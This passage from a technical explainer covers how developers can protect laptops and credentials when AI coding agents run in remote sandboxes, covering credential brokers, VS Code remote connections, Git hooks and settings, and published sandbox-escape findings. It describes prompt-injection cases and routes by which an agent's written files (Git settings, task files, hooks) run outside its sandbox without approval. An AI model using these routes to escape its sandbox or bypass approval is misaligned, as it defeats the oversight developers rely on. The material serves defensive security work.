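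The third is a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds a secret to permitted requests. Anthropic uses one for GitHub in the VMs it hosts, and it works as follows:

1. The developer connects a GitHub account, and Anthropic stores the credential, encrypted, on its own servers.
2. The VM receives a different, short-lived credential that is valid only for the session.
3. When Git on the VM contacts GitHub, the request goes to Anthropic's proxy with the session credential attached.
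4. The proxy checks the session credential and applies its rules. For instance, it refuses requests to GitHub's programming interface (API) for repositories that the developer has not attached to the session.
5. The proxy substitutes the real GitHub credential and sends the request on.

A compromised package on the VM can steal the session credential, but GitHub does not accept it. However, the proxy attaches the developer's own GitHub access, not a separate identity, so GitHub applies whatever permissions came with that access.

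Anthropic offers a similar service, called "network secrets", for other APIs. The developer stores a key and lists the hosts that should receive it, and a proxy adds the key to requests after they leave the VM. Listing a host also lets the VM contact it, with a few exceptions, even if the network settings would otherwise block it. The key is available in every session that uses the environment, whoever started it.

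Developers can undo this protection by putting their own GitHub token in the environment settings. Anthropic passes the token into the VM unchanged, where any command can read it. Secrets can also reach the VM when a developer uploads a repository directly from the laptop. On macOS and Linux, Anthropic leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names typical of keys and passwords, but on Windows it uploads uncommitted changes to tracked files whatever their names. On every system, an upload that includes the project's full history also includes any secrets in earlier commits.

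OpenAI recommends brokers to developers who build their own agent services. Its *Sandbox security* warns that keeping a secret in a secure store does not protect it once it is placed in the coding agent's environment, because the agent's code can read it there. One OpenAI key stays readable inside the sandbox, but OpenAI has restricted it to connecting environments, so a thief could not use it for anything else in the API.

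OpenAI's cloud service for Codex instead limits when secrets are available. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the secrets a developer configures are available only while a setup phase installs the project's dependencies, and Codex removes them before the coding agent starts work. This protects the secrets from a misled model, but less well from a compromised package. The s1ngularity malware ran during installation, when the secrets are present and the network is open in this design.

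GitHub's products differ in the access they give coding agents to secrets. Copilot's cloud agent receives the secrets that an administrator assigns to it as environment variables, except those reserved for tool servers. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* adds that GitHub masks the values in session logs, but scripts that Copilot runs can still use them. For Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) sets the stricter goal of giving agents no access to secrets. Separate containers hold the credentials for the model and the tools.

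A broker can also protect a sandbox that the developer runs. Docker's product for local microVMs keeps the secrets in the laptop's keychain and gives the coding agent only a placeholder. A proxy on the laptop inserts the real value into approved requests. If a remote VM keeps working when the laptop is closed, the broker has to run somewhere that stays on and that the coding agent can't control.

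### What a broker still permits

Suppose the example's remote VM can use a token that allows pushes to one repository, and a broker holds the token and applies the same rules as Anthropic's GitHub proxy. If an attacker takes control of the coding agent through a prompt injection, the attacker cannot read the token but can send requests that use it.

| Attempt | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
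| Copy the GitHub token for later use | Fails | The token never enters the VM |
| Read another private repository through GitHub's API | Refused | The broker serves only attached repositories |
| Delete a branch | Refused | A rule in the broker |
| Push harmful code to a new branch | Permitted | The coding agent needs this access for its work |
| Push to the branch that feeds the live site | Depends | Branch protection on GitHub |
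| Start automatic jobs by pushing | Depends | The repository's settings for such jobs |

The attempt on the live site's branch matters most, because merged code goes straight to customers. *Beyond permission prompts*, an earlier Anthropic description of the proxy, said that the proxy checked, for example, that the coding agent pushed only to the configured branch. Anthropic's current documentation states that the proxy does not limit which branches a push can update, and directs developers to GitHub's branch protection rules.

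GitHub applies those rules to the access that the developer connected, and Anthropic warns that a rule will not block the push if that access can bypass it. A developer who works alone usually administers the repository and may well have an exemption. Giving the coding agent a separate identity lets the developer protect the main branch against it and keep the exemption for themselves.

A push to a side branch can also do damage if it starts automatic jobs. GitHub warns that these jobs may have access to sensitive secrets. When Copilot pushes changes to a pull request, GitHub by default does not run the jobs until someone with write access approves them, but repository administrators can turn this requirement off. Without such a check, a token for one repository may give indirect access to any credentials its jobs hold, which is how Nx lost its npm token.

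Some brokers examine requests more closely. A tutorial from NVIDIA for its OpenShell sandbox sets up a proxy that lets the coding agent read from GitHub but blocks and logs attempts to write. That would suit an agent that only reviews code, but in the example the proxy would keep the work from leaving the VM unless the developer fetched it another way.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows instead hold back every write until the coding agent has finished. Automatic checks then confirm that the workflow permits that type of change, limit the number of changes (to three pull requests per run, for example), and remove unwanted content such as web addresses. These checks would stop an attacker from flooding the project with pull requests, but one with a well-hidden flaw in its code could still pass, and the developer would have to catch it in review.

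A broker also has no control over private code already on the VM's disk. The coding agent can send that code to any outside address the VM is allowed to contact, without using the GitHub token. The broker doesn't control a second Git login that reaches the VM by another route, either. If a developer who is signed in to GitHub connects VS Code to the VM to debug the coding agent's work, the VM may regain access to all of the developer's repositories, as Huang's did.

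## Can a remote machine run code on the laptop through the editor?

The Git login that reappeared on Huang's Raspberry Pi came through VS Code's remote connection, which also makes a program on the remote machine part of the editor on the laptop. The security company Calif found that, under default settings, a remote machine could use this connection to run code on the laptop, as Microsoft's own warning suggests.

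### How the editor works across two machines

When a developer opens a folder on the remote VM, the window stays on the laptop and most of the work moves to the VM. Microsoft's *Remote Development FAQ* calls the program that the editor installs there the VS Code Server. As well as handling files and commands, it hosts extensions, the add-ons that supply features such as language support and debugging. Over SSH, the two halves connect as follows:

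1. The editor logs in to the VM and looks for a running VS Code Server. If it finds none, it installs or starts one.
2. The server creates a random key and, by default, listens on a random network port that only programs on the VM can reach.
3. The editor makes a second SSH connection, which forwards that port to the laptop.
4. The window on the laptop connects through the forwarded port and presents the key.

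According to VS Code's manual, the key is stored in a file on the VM that only the developer's account can read, so a coding agent running under that account can read it.

VS Code runs extensions in a process called the extension host, and Microsoft's *Extension Host* explains that each machine can have one. Extensions that only change the editor's appearance, such as colour themes, run on the laptop and can use its files. Most others run on the VM, where the project is stored. VS Code chooses where each extension runs, but the extension's author can override that choice.

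An extension on the VM can still add panels and buttons to the window on the laptop. Microsoft designed the extension API to hide the difference between local and remote work, so that most extensions run remotely unchanged. An extension on the VM can therefore make many of the same requests of the editor as one on the laptop.

The editor does have internal barriers. The code-analysis company Sonar explains in a write-up of a 2023 conference talk that VS Code's interface runs in a built-in browser with few privileges. The interface cannot write files or start programs itself, so it sends such requests to more privileged processes. VS Code puts untrusted content, such as a previewed document, in a more restricted area that cannot contact those processes. These barriers protect the laptop from a malicious document, but extensions run on the privileged side of them.

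### A connection for machines the developer trusts

Microsoft tells developers on the page for Remote-SSH, the VS Code extension that makes these connections, to connect only to secure machines that they trust and whose owner they trust. A developer who rents a VM can probably trust its owner but has less reason to trust the machine once a coding agent runs there, as with agent forwarding.

Sonar also concludes that the client and the server have to trust each other, so the connection is not a security boundary. A security boundary should hold even when the other side is hostile, and the vendor would treat its failure as a bug. If a compromised VM ran a program on the laptop through Remote-SSH, Microsoft could reply that it had warned of this.

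Microsoft's FAQ does not repeat the warning about the laptop, so a developer who reads only the FAQ could easily miss it. The FAQ lists improved security among the benefits of separating development environments. Its answer about how the extensions secure access covers SSH's encryption and login, and the server's limited rights on the remote machine.

### What Calif found

Calif's *Vibe Hacking* describes a red-team engagement, in which a company hires security specialists to attack it as a test. The team had compromised a server that was supposed to be completely isolated, but a developer was using it for remote work with Cursor, which gave the team a path to the internal network. An extension on the server could open a terminal on the developer's own machine and run commands in it. Calif reports that this works under the default settings of both Cursor and VS Code.

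The post is undated but refers to the Fly.io article of February 2025, so it was written later. Calif does not give version numbers or make clear whether the team used the route during the engagement. Still, its finding fits Microsoft's warning, so there is little reason to doubt that the route existed. Calif reports no attacks by criminals, and its post does not indicate how common they might be.

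Calif proposes that the editor ask for approval when a remote extension tries to open a terminal on the laptop or type into an open one. This could work better than asking developers to approve a coding agent's commands one by one. Remote extensions presumably have few good reasons to use a laptop terminal, so the prompt would rarely appear and developers would be less likely to approve it out of habit. Calif says the change would block the attack it describes, but expects that other routes exist and that closing all of them would take significant effort.

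In the meantime, Calif suggests watching the editor's server folder on the remote machine for unexpected changes. It concedes that this offers little protection if an attacker fully controls that machine.

According to Calif, Microsoft has suggested that it will not change the extension to meet developers' expectation of isolation, but Calif does not quote Microsoft's reply. It is unclear whether Microsoft has changed the defaults since. The warning on the extension's page makes no exception for newer versions, and Microsoft's guides to Workspace Trust and AI security do not mention the kind of approval step Calif proposed. Until a release note or a test shows otherwise, it is safer for developers to assume that the route is still open.

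Calif says Cursor inherited the weakness from VS Code's extension. Microsoft does not license its VS Code Server for use by other editors, so a fix in Microsoft's version might reach Cursor and other editors based on VS Code later, or not at all.

### Bugs that updates did fix

Remote-SSH has also had ordinary bugs, which Microsoft fixed. CVE-2020-17148 let an attacker run a command on the laptop through a specially made link. Shielder's *Remote Command Execution in Visual Studio Code Remote Development Extension*, the discoverer's advisory, traces the bug to the way the extension started the laptop's SSH program, which could treat text from the link as one of its options. The developer had to open the link, but the attacker did not need to compromise the developer's usual remote machine. STAR Labs' *Visual Studio* (2020), an entry in a vulnerability database, rates the bug "Important", lists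 the December 2020 fix and links to no known exploits.

STAR Labs' *Visual Studio Code* (2024) classifies CVE-2024-49049 as an elevation of privilege, meaning that someone who already had limited access to a machine could gain more. The attack required no action from the developer. Microsoft fixed the bug in November 2024 and considered exploitation less likely. The entry's severity score indicates that the damage stays within the same security domain, which suggests that the bug was not a way to get from the remote machine to the laptop.

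Installing the updates fixes both bugs but doesn't change the trust between the two machines. Calif gives no CVE number for its finding, so a company that checks its laptops against lists of numbered vulnerabilities could find every editor up to date and still be exposed.

Sonar describes another bug, CVE-2022-41034, with an effect close to what Calif found. Content in a restricted part of the editor could trigger one of the editor's own commands and open a terminal running a program the attacker chose. The bug received a CVE number because displayed content is not supposed to be able to do this, whereas Remote-SSH comes with a warning that the remote machine may be able to.

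Two entries over several years offer little reassurance, partly because Remote-SSH's source code is not public, which makes independent review harder. Researchers also have less reason to look for bugs, since Microsoft told Sonar that it had stopped paying rewards for bugs in VS Code extensions in August 2020. Sonar learned this after receiving $30,000 for one bug, apparently by mistake, and nothing for a similar one a year later. Microsoft may have changed its policy since.

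### What Workspace Trust covers

Workspace Trust, which Microsoft introduced in May 2021, is VS Code's protection against malicious projects. By default, a new folder opens in Restricted Mode with a banner that lets the developer trust it. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* lists what Restricted Mode disables or limits:

- coding agents, terminals and debugging;
- tasks, which are commands that a project can define for the editor to run;
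- project settings that could point the editor to a harmful program;
- extensions that have not declared that they are safe to use with untrusted projects.

Workspace trust is useful when the developer opens an unfamiliar project on the laptop. In February 2026, after reports of attacks through project files, a VS Code team member argued that "workspace trust is literally the protection here". Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026) quotes them as saying that running code from a project is part of the purpose of an editor like VS Code.

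A developer using a remote VM may trust the project completely but still have doubts about the machine. VS Code's prompt refers to the project's authors, who in the example are the developer and perhaps some colleagues, so the developer will probably say yes. The editor does not run coding agents in an untrusted folder, and by default it does not open terminals there, so anyone who connects to use a coding agent has to trust the folder first. The decision also applies in VS Code's separate window for agent sessions.

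Staying in Restricted Mode may not protect the laptop if the VM is hostile. Microsoft cautions that Workspace Trust can't stop a malicious extension from ignoring Restricted Mode. On a remote connection, most extensions run in a process on the VM, where an attacker may be able to tamper with it. Microsoft's guide does not discuss hostile servers or explain whether Restricted Mode would block a remote extension's request for a terminal on the laptop.

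In VS Code, developers also decide whether to trust extension publishers and tool servers, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. These decisions help developers avoid installing something harmful by mistake, but they are less useful against an attacker who already controls the VM and does not need the developer to install anything.

By default, VS Code trusts some remote environments more than an unfamiliar folder. It automatically trusts GitHub Codespaces (development machines hosted by GitHub) and running Docker containers that the developer attaches the editor to. Microsoft says developers should already have a high level of trust in these managed environments. But a developer who put a coding agent in a container because the agent might misbehave does not trust that container. VS Code also trusts windows with no folder open by default, and Microsoft's guide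 doesn't specify whether this includes windows connected to a remote machine.

### What the newer agent sessions can ask for

VS Code's newer remote agent sessions run in the agent host on the VM. The laptop displays them in the Agents window, a separate view for managing sessions, and sends them instructions from there. Lourens and colleagues explain that basic work no longer has to pass through the extension host.

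The agent host and the laptop communicate through the Agent Host Protocol, a published set of message types. Microsoft's *Common Types* includes requests that the agent host can send to read, write, list, copy, move or delete files on the laptop. The laptop's software may allow the request, refuse it or ask the developer, and can withdraw permission later. One intended use is to let the agent host fetch plugins that the laptop offers to the session.

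The protocol has no request for opening a terminal on the laptop. Only the laptop's side can request a new terminal, which the agent host then opens on the VM. This access is narrower than what Calif found in the older connection. Permission to write files could still be dangerous, because the laptop might later run one of them.

The VM can also call tools that the laptop makes available to the session, and what it can do this way depends on the tools. GitHub (2026) announced in July that VS Code's browser tools were on by default, so a coding agent could open pages, read them and take screenshots in the editor's built-in browser. A tool from an extension could do much more, but VS Code offers extension tools only in chats in an editor window where the extension is running.

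The protocol does not require the laptop's software to ask the developer before it grants access to a file. Neither VS Code's description of the agent host nor its security guide explains how the editor decides whether to grant access, so a developer can't tell from these pages whether a request to read a file on the laptop would produce a prompt.

The answer may also change, because Microsoft's *Specification Overview* labels the protocol a working draft and warns of incompatible changes. The same page lists only notifications and responses from the agent host to the laptop, not requests, so Microsoft's descriptions of the protocol are inconsistent.

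VS Code's security guide focuses on protecting the remote machine from someone who connects to it. It advises developers to connect only from devices they trust, to require a login for dev tunnels, and to protect the account they used to register the machine. It contains no advice on protecting the laptop from a compromised agent host.

Two optional features deserve care on a laptop that connects to a sandbox:

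- **Sharing the laptop.** A developer can make the laptop itself available for remote sessions, for example to continue a task from a phone. Other devices can then use the laptop's sessions, tools and project files, so the laptop takes on the role that the VM has in the example.
- **Delegating work.** An experimental feature lets a coding agent start sessions on other machines connected to the same Agents window. The usual approval rules apply, but these may be permissive. A laptop that is connected to both the sandbox and a trusted server is a poor place to turn this feature on.

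Developers can also easily end up with more than the narrower connection. Those who follow VS Code's instructions for editing and debugging the remote project alongside the chat open it through Remote Development, for instance with Remote-SSH, which adds the older, broader connection.

### Browsers, forwarded ports and terminals

Other ways of connecting expose less of the laptop, mainly because the program on the laptop does less. The table assumes that the developer has not turned on agent forwarding or other optional features.

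| Connection | What the remote VM can ask of the laptop | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code or Cursor over SSH | Many of the things an extension can ask of the editor, including commands in a laptop terminal | No approval step under the defaults that Calif describes |
| Remote session in the Agents window | Use of tools that the laptop lends; access to files | Approval rules for tools; for files, a decision by the editor that Microsoft does not explain |
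| Forwarded port, opened in a browser | What an ordinary web page can ask | The browser's limits on web pages |
| Agents window in a browser | What an ordinary web page can ask | The browser's limits on web pages |
| Plain SSH terminal | Display of text | The terminal program |

Port forwarding lets the laptop connect to a server on the VM, usually to preview a website. Normally, programs on the laptop start each connection and the VM can only respond. SSH can also forward ports in the other direction, which lets programs on the VM connect to a service on the laptop, so developers should check which kind they have set up.

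A previewed page can still run scripts in the laptop's browser. Sonar warns that websites can trick a browser into sending requests to services meant only for programs on the same computer. For example, Kirill Efimov of the security company Snyk found that a malicious website could overwrite files in the developer's home directory through a VS Code extension that played sounds as the developer typed. The extension had over 135,000 installs. Sonar thought newer browser protections would probably stop a similar attack on VS Code itself, which suggests that keeping the browser up to date helps. These attacks are also a reason not to leave unnecessary services running on the laptop.

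VS Code's built-in browser can preview a web app on the VM without a forwarded port. The page then opens inside the desktop editor, and the developer can let the coding agent interact with it.

With the browser version of the Agents window, the VM has no desktop editor to send requests to, which reduces the risk to the laptop. The browser version cannot connect directly over SSH, so the developer has to use a dev tunnel or register the VM with a GitHub account, and relies more on that account as a result. If the developer registers the VM, GitHub also stores a copy of the session's activity, and the conversation is not end-to-end encrypted.

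Using a dev tunnel from the desktop editor does not bring the same benefit. Microsoft describes the tunnel as a link between a VS Code client and the remote machine, so the same program still runs on the laptop. The FAQ describes a similar arrangement for containers, where Docker's channel replaces SSH. Changing the channel alone is unlikely to remove the trust that Microsoft warns about.

A plain terminal exposes the least. The VM sends text, which the terminal program on the laptop displays, but the VM has no general way to request a file from the laptop or start a program on it. Terminal programs also act on control codes in the text, such as those that change colours or the window's title, so a bug in the terminal program could still put the laptop at risk.

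Some editors can work through such a session. *VSCode’s SSH Agent Is Bananas* contrasts VS Code with Tramp, an Emacs feature that works on remote files by sending ordinary shell commands. Tramp does not install its own server on the remote machine, so nothing there corresponds to VS Code's extension host. But the article focuses on what VS Code does to the remote machine and does not test whether a hostile server could attack Emacs on the laptop.

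## How can files brought back from the sandbox run on the laptop?

A developer who uses only a plain terminal, with no editor connection or forwarded keys, still has to bring the finished files back from the remote VM. Some of those files contain instructions for programs on the laptop. A coding agent or a compromised package can change such a file on the VM, and the laptop may run it even after the developer has deleted the VM.

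### What Git copies and what it leaves behind

A Git project on disk usually consists of the working files, which the developer edits, and a folder called .git, which holds the project's history, its hooks and the settings for that copy of the repository.

Git runs hooks at many points in ordinary work, including before a commit, after a checkout (switching the working files to another branch) and after a merge, according to Git's handbook. Teams use hooks to check code style or run tests.

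Git's settings can be as dangerous as its hooks, because some of them specify a program for Git to run. For example, core.fsmonitor specifies a helper that lists changed files so that Git doesn't have to scan the whole project. Git runs this helper even for commands that appear to be read-only, such as `git status`.

A clone makes a new copy of a repository, and a fetch adds the latest history to an existing copy. Neither copies hooks or settings from the other machine. Git's manual therefore says it is generally safe to clone a repository with untrusted content and look through its history. The same passage warns against running any Git command in a project whose .git folder came from an untrusted source.

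A synchronised folder normally copies everything, including .git, and so does a zip archive of the whole project. With a shared mount, one machine opens a folder on the other's disk, so both use the same hooks and settings. Nieder, a Git developer, warned on Git's mailing list in 2017 that in a shared directory, the least privileged person who can write to the settings may be able to run commands as the most privileged person working there. In the running example, the coding agent can write to the settings, so it may be able to run commands as the developer.

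By default, Git refuses to run in a repository that belongs to another user, a safeguard meant for shared computers. This rarely helps with returned files, because files that the developer's own account unpacks or synchronises belong to the developer. Git's manual gives an untrusted zip file as an example.

Nieder proposed that Git obey only a short list of safe settings from a repository. King, another Git developer, agreed that this was safer than a list of forbidden settings but expected that some innocent-looking option would still be exploitable. King wondered about a mode that ignored nearly all of a repository's settings, which would break some features. Git adopted neither idea as its default. According to the manual for version 2.53, from February 2026, Git still runs the commands in a repository's settings and hooks "in the usual way".

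Developers who already have a suspicious project folder can make a clean copy by cloning it on the same machine, using an option described in the Git manual. This also carries some risk, because the part of Git that serves the clone has to read the untrusted folder. According to the manual, the safest approach is to serve the repository as an unprivileged user. Fetching to the laptop from the remote VM over SSH has a similar benefit, because that part of Git runs on the VM.

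### Hooks that arrive with the code

Teams often want everyone to use the same hooks, so they keep them in an ordinary project folder that Git does copy. Each new team member then usually copies the scripts into .git or links to them, according to *git hooks*, a developer's notes on the subject. Git's reference page on hooks also describes a setting that points Git to a different hooks folder. Some projects install the hooks automatically when someone installs the dependencies.

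Copied hooks stay as they were when the developer copied them, but linked hooks change with the branch. A developer may have read every script in the folder before linking it a year ago, but if the coding agent edited the pre-commit script yesterday, the laptop will run the new version at the first commit after the merge. The edit would not look strange, because fixing a failing style check is a normal task for a coding agent.

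A clone can also bring in settings when one repository contains another. A "bare" repository has history and settings but no working files, and Git can copy one like any other folder in a project. Git's documentation warns of attacks in which a developer clones such a project and then runs a Git command inside the nested repository. Developers who don't use bare repositories can block this by setting `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit` in their global configuration, which the cloned project can't override.

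### Bugs that broke the clone rule

Two recent bugs let a repository's hooks run on the machine that cloned it. Both involved submodules (other repositories that a project includes as folders) and symbolic links (file-system entries that redirect to another location).

The first, CVE-2024-32002, could make Git write a submodule's files into a .git folder, where a hook would run before the clone had finished. The victim had to clone the project with its submodules, on a file system that supports symbolic links and ignores letter case. Macs normally have such a file system. Git's developers fixed the bug in May 2024, in version 2.45.1 and updates to older versions.

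The second, CVE-2025-48384, involved submodules whose paths ended in an invisible character. GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* explains that Git dropped the character when it read the path back from its settings, and so put the submodule in the wrong place. If a symbolic link led from there to the submodule's hooks folder, an attacker's hook could run after the checkout. The discoverer's post (dgl.cx, 2025) adds that an attacker could write files almost anywhere on the disk, and that an exploit for the 2024 bug needed only trivial changes to work for this one.

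Tenable's *CVE-2025-48384* lists fixes in Git 2.50.1 and in updates to seven older series, going back to 2.43.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48384*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, links the bug to the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It also lists Apple's Xcode before version 26 as affected. Developer tools can include their own copy of Git, so a laptop may have both an updated Git and a vulnerable one.

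In the running example, exploiting CVE-2025-48384 would have required Git to set up the submodule as well as fetch the malicious branch. It is therefore worth asking why a branch that was supposed to fix a typo adds a submodule.

Git has long had this kind of problem. GitHub's *Vulnerability announced* describes an earlier bug that let a repository overwrite Git's settings during a clone or checkout on Mac and Windows. The clone rule is still the best protection Git offers for returned work, but it needs a recent version of Git.

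### Coding agents that run Git too early

On 1 September 2026, the security company Manifold published a set of flaws it called GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight of them in seven command-line coding agents. These agents run Git in the background to check the current branch and which files have changed. If the repository's settings name a program, Git starts it outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. The model isn't involved in this, so its training can't prevent it.

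OpenAI published its own records for Codex on the same day. According to one, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, the program could read, change or delete the user's files. The attack works only if the repository's settings arrive intact, and OpenAI notes that an ordinary clone doesn't preserve them. In Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, Manifold says they can arrive through a shared zip file, a shared drive, a synchronised folder or a USB stick.

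GitSpawn therefore matters to a developer who synchronises the project from the VM and also runs a coding agent on the laptop, perhaps to review the first agent's work. The agent on the laptop can start the attacker's program before it reads any code.

OpenAI fixed Codex, and Cursor fixed its own product. The maintainers of goose, an open-source coding agent, fixed it in version 1.44.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026). Anthropic fixed the main flaw in Claude Code with version 2.1.196. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, tested version 2.1.259 and found that flaw closed, at least when the program runs a single prompt and exits. When Manifold retested on 1 September, a second flaw, in Claude Code's paid review feature, could still be exploited, as could the flaws in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build.

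paddo is more worried about how Anthropic fixed it. In 2021, VS Code's developers solved the same problem by running no Git commands until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code instead removes dangerous settings each time it calls Git, so every new feature that calls Git needs the same treatment. The history supports this criticism. Anthropic had changed Claude Code in November 2025 so that it no longer ran Git before the trust question, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version from June 2026. The review feature was newer than the first fix and did not inherit it.

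OpenAI's records show why dangerous settings are difficult to remove one by one. Besides the flaw in the file-monitoring setting, there are at least two others. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* covers the setting that chooses the hooks folder, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers a third way to make Git start a program. OpenCVE does not list this third flaw as one that attackers are known to have used.

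Files from the sandbox could run a program on the laptop even if the developer uses no coding agents there. Many developers set their terminal prompt to show the current branch, which the terminal finds by running Git. Sonar found that most such prompts were vulnerable by default, so opening a terminal in a synchronised project could be enough to run a program named in the project's Git settings. Manifold advises anyone who receives a repository as files to read its settings first and to treat any setting that names a program as able to run it.

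### Project files that start programs

Workspace configuration is harder to keep out than Git settings because it consists of ordinary project files that any branch can contain. In VS Code, a task file can define commands for building or testing the project, and some tasks can start when the developer opens the folder. Coding agents have their own hooks, which run a command at set points in a session. Python projects often have a virtual environment, a folder with its own copy of the Python interpreter, and an editor may run that interpreter just to check its version.

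Settings for tool servers, which give a coding agent extra abilities, can also start programs. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex started a server defined in a malicious project's settings as soon as the project was open, even if the user hadn't asked for the tool. Datadog also looked for Claude Code settings other than hooks that could run programs in a trusted project, since developers who have read about malicious hooks will probably check hooks first.

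Most products ask the user to trust a project before acting on such files, but they don't always ask in time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports a flaw in Cursor's command-line coding agent that Manifold published in August 2026. A cloned repository could run a command before the trust question appeared, and the command ran outside the sandbox even if the developer had turned the sandbox on. Cursor changed the behaviour three days after the report but classed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. The flaw affected ordinary clones, so fetching a branch instead of synchronising a folder would probably not have prevented the problem.

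Another approach is to stop the coding agent from writing these files unnoticed. Since version 1.104, VS Code's coding agent has had to ask before editing certain files, as Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) explains. By default, these include dotfiles, common system folders and anything outside the project. This helps when someone is watching the session. But a developer who has turned off approval prompts to let the agent work overnight won't be asked, and a compromised package on the remote VM can write to the same files without using the editor.

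### Real attacks through task files

Criminals already use task files against developers. On 20 January 2026, Jamf Threat Labs, the research group of an Apple device management and security company, described attacks that often began with a fake job application. The victim received a technical assignment in a GitHub or GitLab repository, cloned it and opened it in VS Code. When the victim trusted the project, VS Code ran the attackers' command from the task file. On Macs, the command downloaded another program that could keep running after the victim closed the editor.

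The task file arrived through an ordinary clone, so the attackers did not need a copied .git folder. They also did not need a bug in VS Code or Git.

Jamf's report led to a long argument on the discussion site Hacker News, which Visual Studio Magazine summarised. Daniel Imms, the VS Code team member who defended Workspace Trust, blamed victims' decisions to trust the projects. He added that turning off automatic tasks would not protect someone who trusts a malicious project, since extensions can also run code from it.

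Critics answered that many people click through the warning without understanding it. One had used VS Code for years and still couldn't define Restricted Mode, and another thought the warning read like boilerplate. Imms defended the vague wording on the grounds that the editor cannot predict what every extension will do, but passed some of the complaints on. The team planned to change the default for automatic tasks in version 1.109, and Imms suggested opening temporary folders in Restricted Mode without asking.

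Imms has the better argument about what trust means, since blocking one kind of file leaves many others that can run code. But the critics are right about the people asked to grant it. A job applicant who wants to finish an assignment has a strong reason to click "yes", which is probably why the attackers chose that situation.

The warning is even weaker for files brought back from a sandbox, which neither side was discussing. The developer in the example trusted the project folder on the laptop long ago, when it contained only the team's code. If the coding agent's branch adds a task file, the folder and the project's owners are still the same, so the developer shouldn't expect to be asked again whether to trust the folder.

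Imms keeps safe projects in one folder that VS Code always trusts and unfamiliar ones in another, where Imms decides each time whether to trust them. As a partial remedy, a developer could clone returned work into a folder like the second and read it there in Restricted Mode before merging it into the trusted copy.

### Running the tests

In the simplest case, the developer runs the returned code on the laptop. Many developers build the project and run its tests before merging a branch, and when they do this on the laptop, the code runs with their permissions.

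*Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* illustrates this with a coding agent that may run only a few harmless-sounding commands, including the one that runs the tests. If the agent can also write a test, that command can do anything the developer's account can, such as delete the home directory. The agent in this example works directly on the developer's computer. When the files come back from a VM, the developer runs the tests instead, with the same result.

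Installing the project's dependencies has the same effect if the branch adds a new package, because packages can run code during installation, as the s1ngularity malware did. No software update can fix this, because test commands are meant to run the project's code. Restricted Mode doesn't help if the developer runs the tests in a separate terminal. The returned code has to run inside a sandbox, either the original VM or a new one.

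### Seven escapes found by Pillar Security

The most detailed public evidence on how files get past a coding agent's sandbox comes from the company Pillar Security. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published on 20 July, summarises seven findings in four products: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and code editor Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a program outside the sandbox later ran or trusted, rather than breaking through the sandbox itself.

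| Product | File or service | What trusted it | Status in the July summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox left open | Sandbox rules that allowed anything not on a list | Google accepted the report but downgraded it; no fix listed |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | The service itself, which took requests from inside the sandbox | Fixed, with an advisory |
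| Cursor | Python interpreter in a virtual environment | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | Git settings, changed by a "safe" command | Codex's list of safe commands, then Git | Fixed in 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a reward |
| Cursor | Hook settings for Claude Code | Cursor, which ran the hooks | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
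| Antigravity | VS Code task file | The editor, which ran the task | Google accepted the report but downgraded it; no fix listed |

Cohen and colleagues sort these into four failure modes. The first is a sandbox that allows everything except a list of dangerous operations, as Antigravity's did on macOS. An operating system has so many features that such a list is likely to miss a dangerous one.

The second, and most common, is workspace configuration that amounts to code. It covers the Python interpreter, the hook settings, the task file and the Git settings in Cursor. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4* (Cohen, 2026) explains the Git case. Cursor's sandbox blocked changes to the settings file in the .git folder, but Git can keep a repository's settings in a folder with another name. Cursor's Git extension ran outside the sandbox and scanned new repositories automatically, so it applied settings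 that the coding agent had just written. Cohen recommends that sandboxes recognise Git's folders by their function, and that the editor ask before trusting a repository that appeared during a session.

The third failure mode is approving commands by name. Codex treated one Git command as safe because it normally only displays information, although some of its options can write files. In Pillar Security's demonstration, hidden instructions in online documentation led Codex to change the repository's settings without asking for approval. The attacker's program started when the developer next ran a routine Git command. Codex did ask for approval when it tried to download a file.

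The fourth is a powerful service outside the sandbox that programs inside can still reach. Docker's background service can start containers with access to the computer's files, so a sandboxed program that can send it requests can use it to reach files outside the sandbox.

Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products. Google praised both Antigravity reports but considered the flaws difficult to exploit. For one of them, Google explained that an attacker would need to trick the user, or that the user would have to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. This reasoning is fair for the average user but less reassuring for someone who uses a sandbox because prompt injections may succeed.

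Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs on developers' computers, so it has an interest in presenting them as a general problem. But the vendors accepted the findings and fixed most of the flaws, and the GitSpawn research independently found similar weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues do not report that criminals have used these flaws.

### Which of them would reach the laptop from a remote VM?

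All seven findings concern sandboxes on the developer's own computer, where the coding agent and the editor share one project folder. On a remote VM, the agent writes to a different disk, so two of the seven would affect only the VM. Two more could reach the laptop in any branch, and the other three could normally reach it only if the whole folder is copied.

The two routes that don't reach the laptop from a remote VM are the Docker service and the gaps in Antigravity's macOS sandbox. Both depend on the coding agent reaching something on the computer where it runs, so on a remote VM it reaches the VM's own Docker service and operating system. A developer could still expose the laptop's Docker service by connecting it to the VM, but the agent would then reach it through a live connection rather than a returned file.

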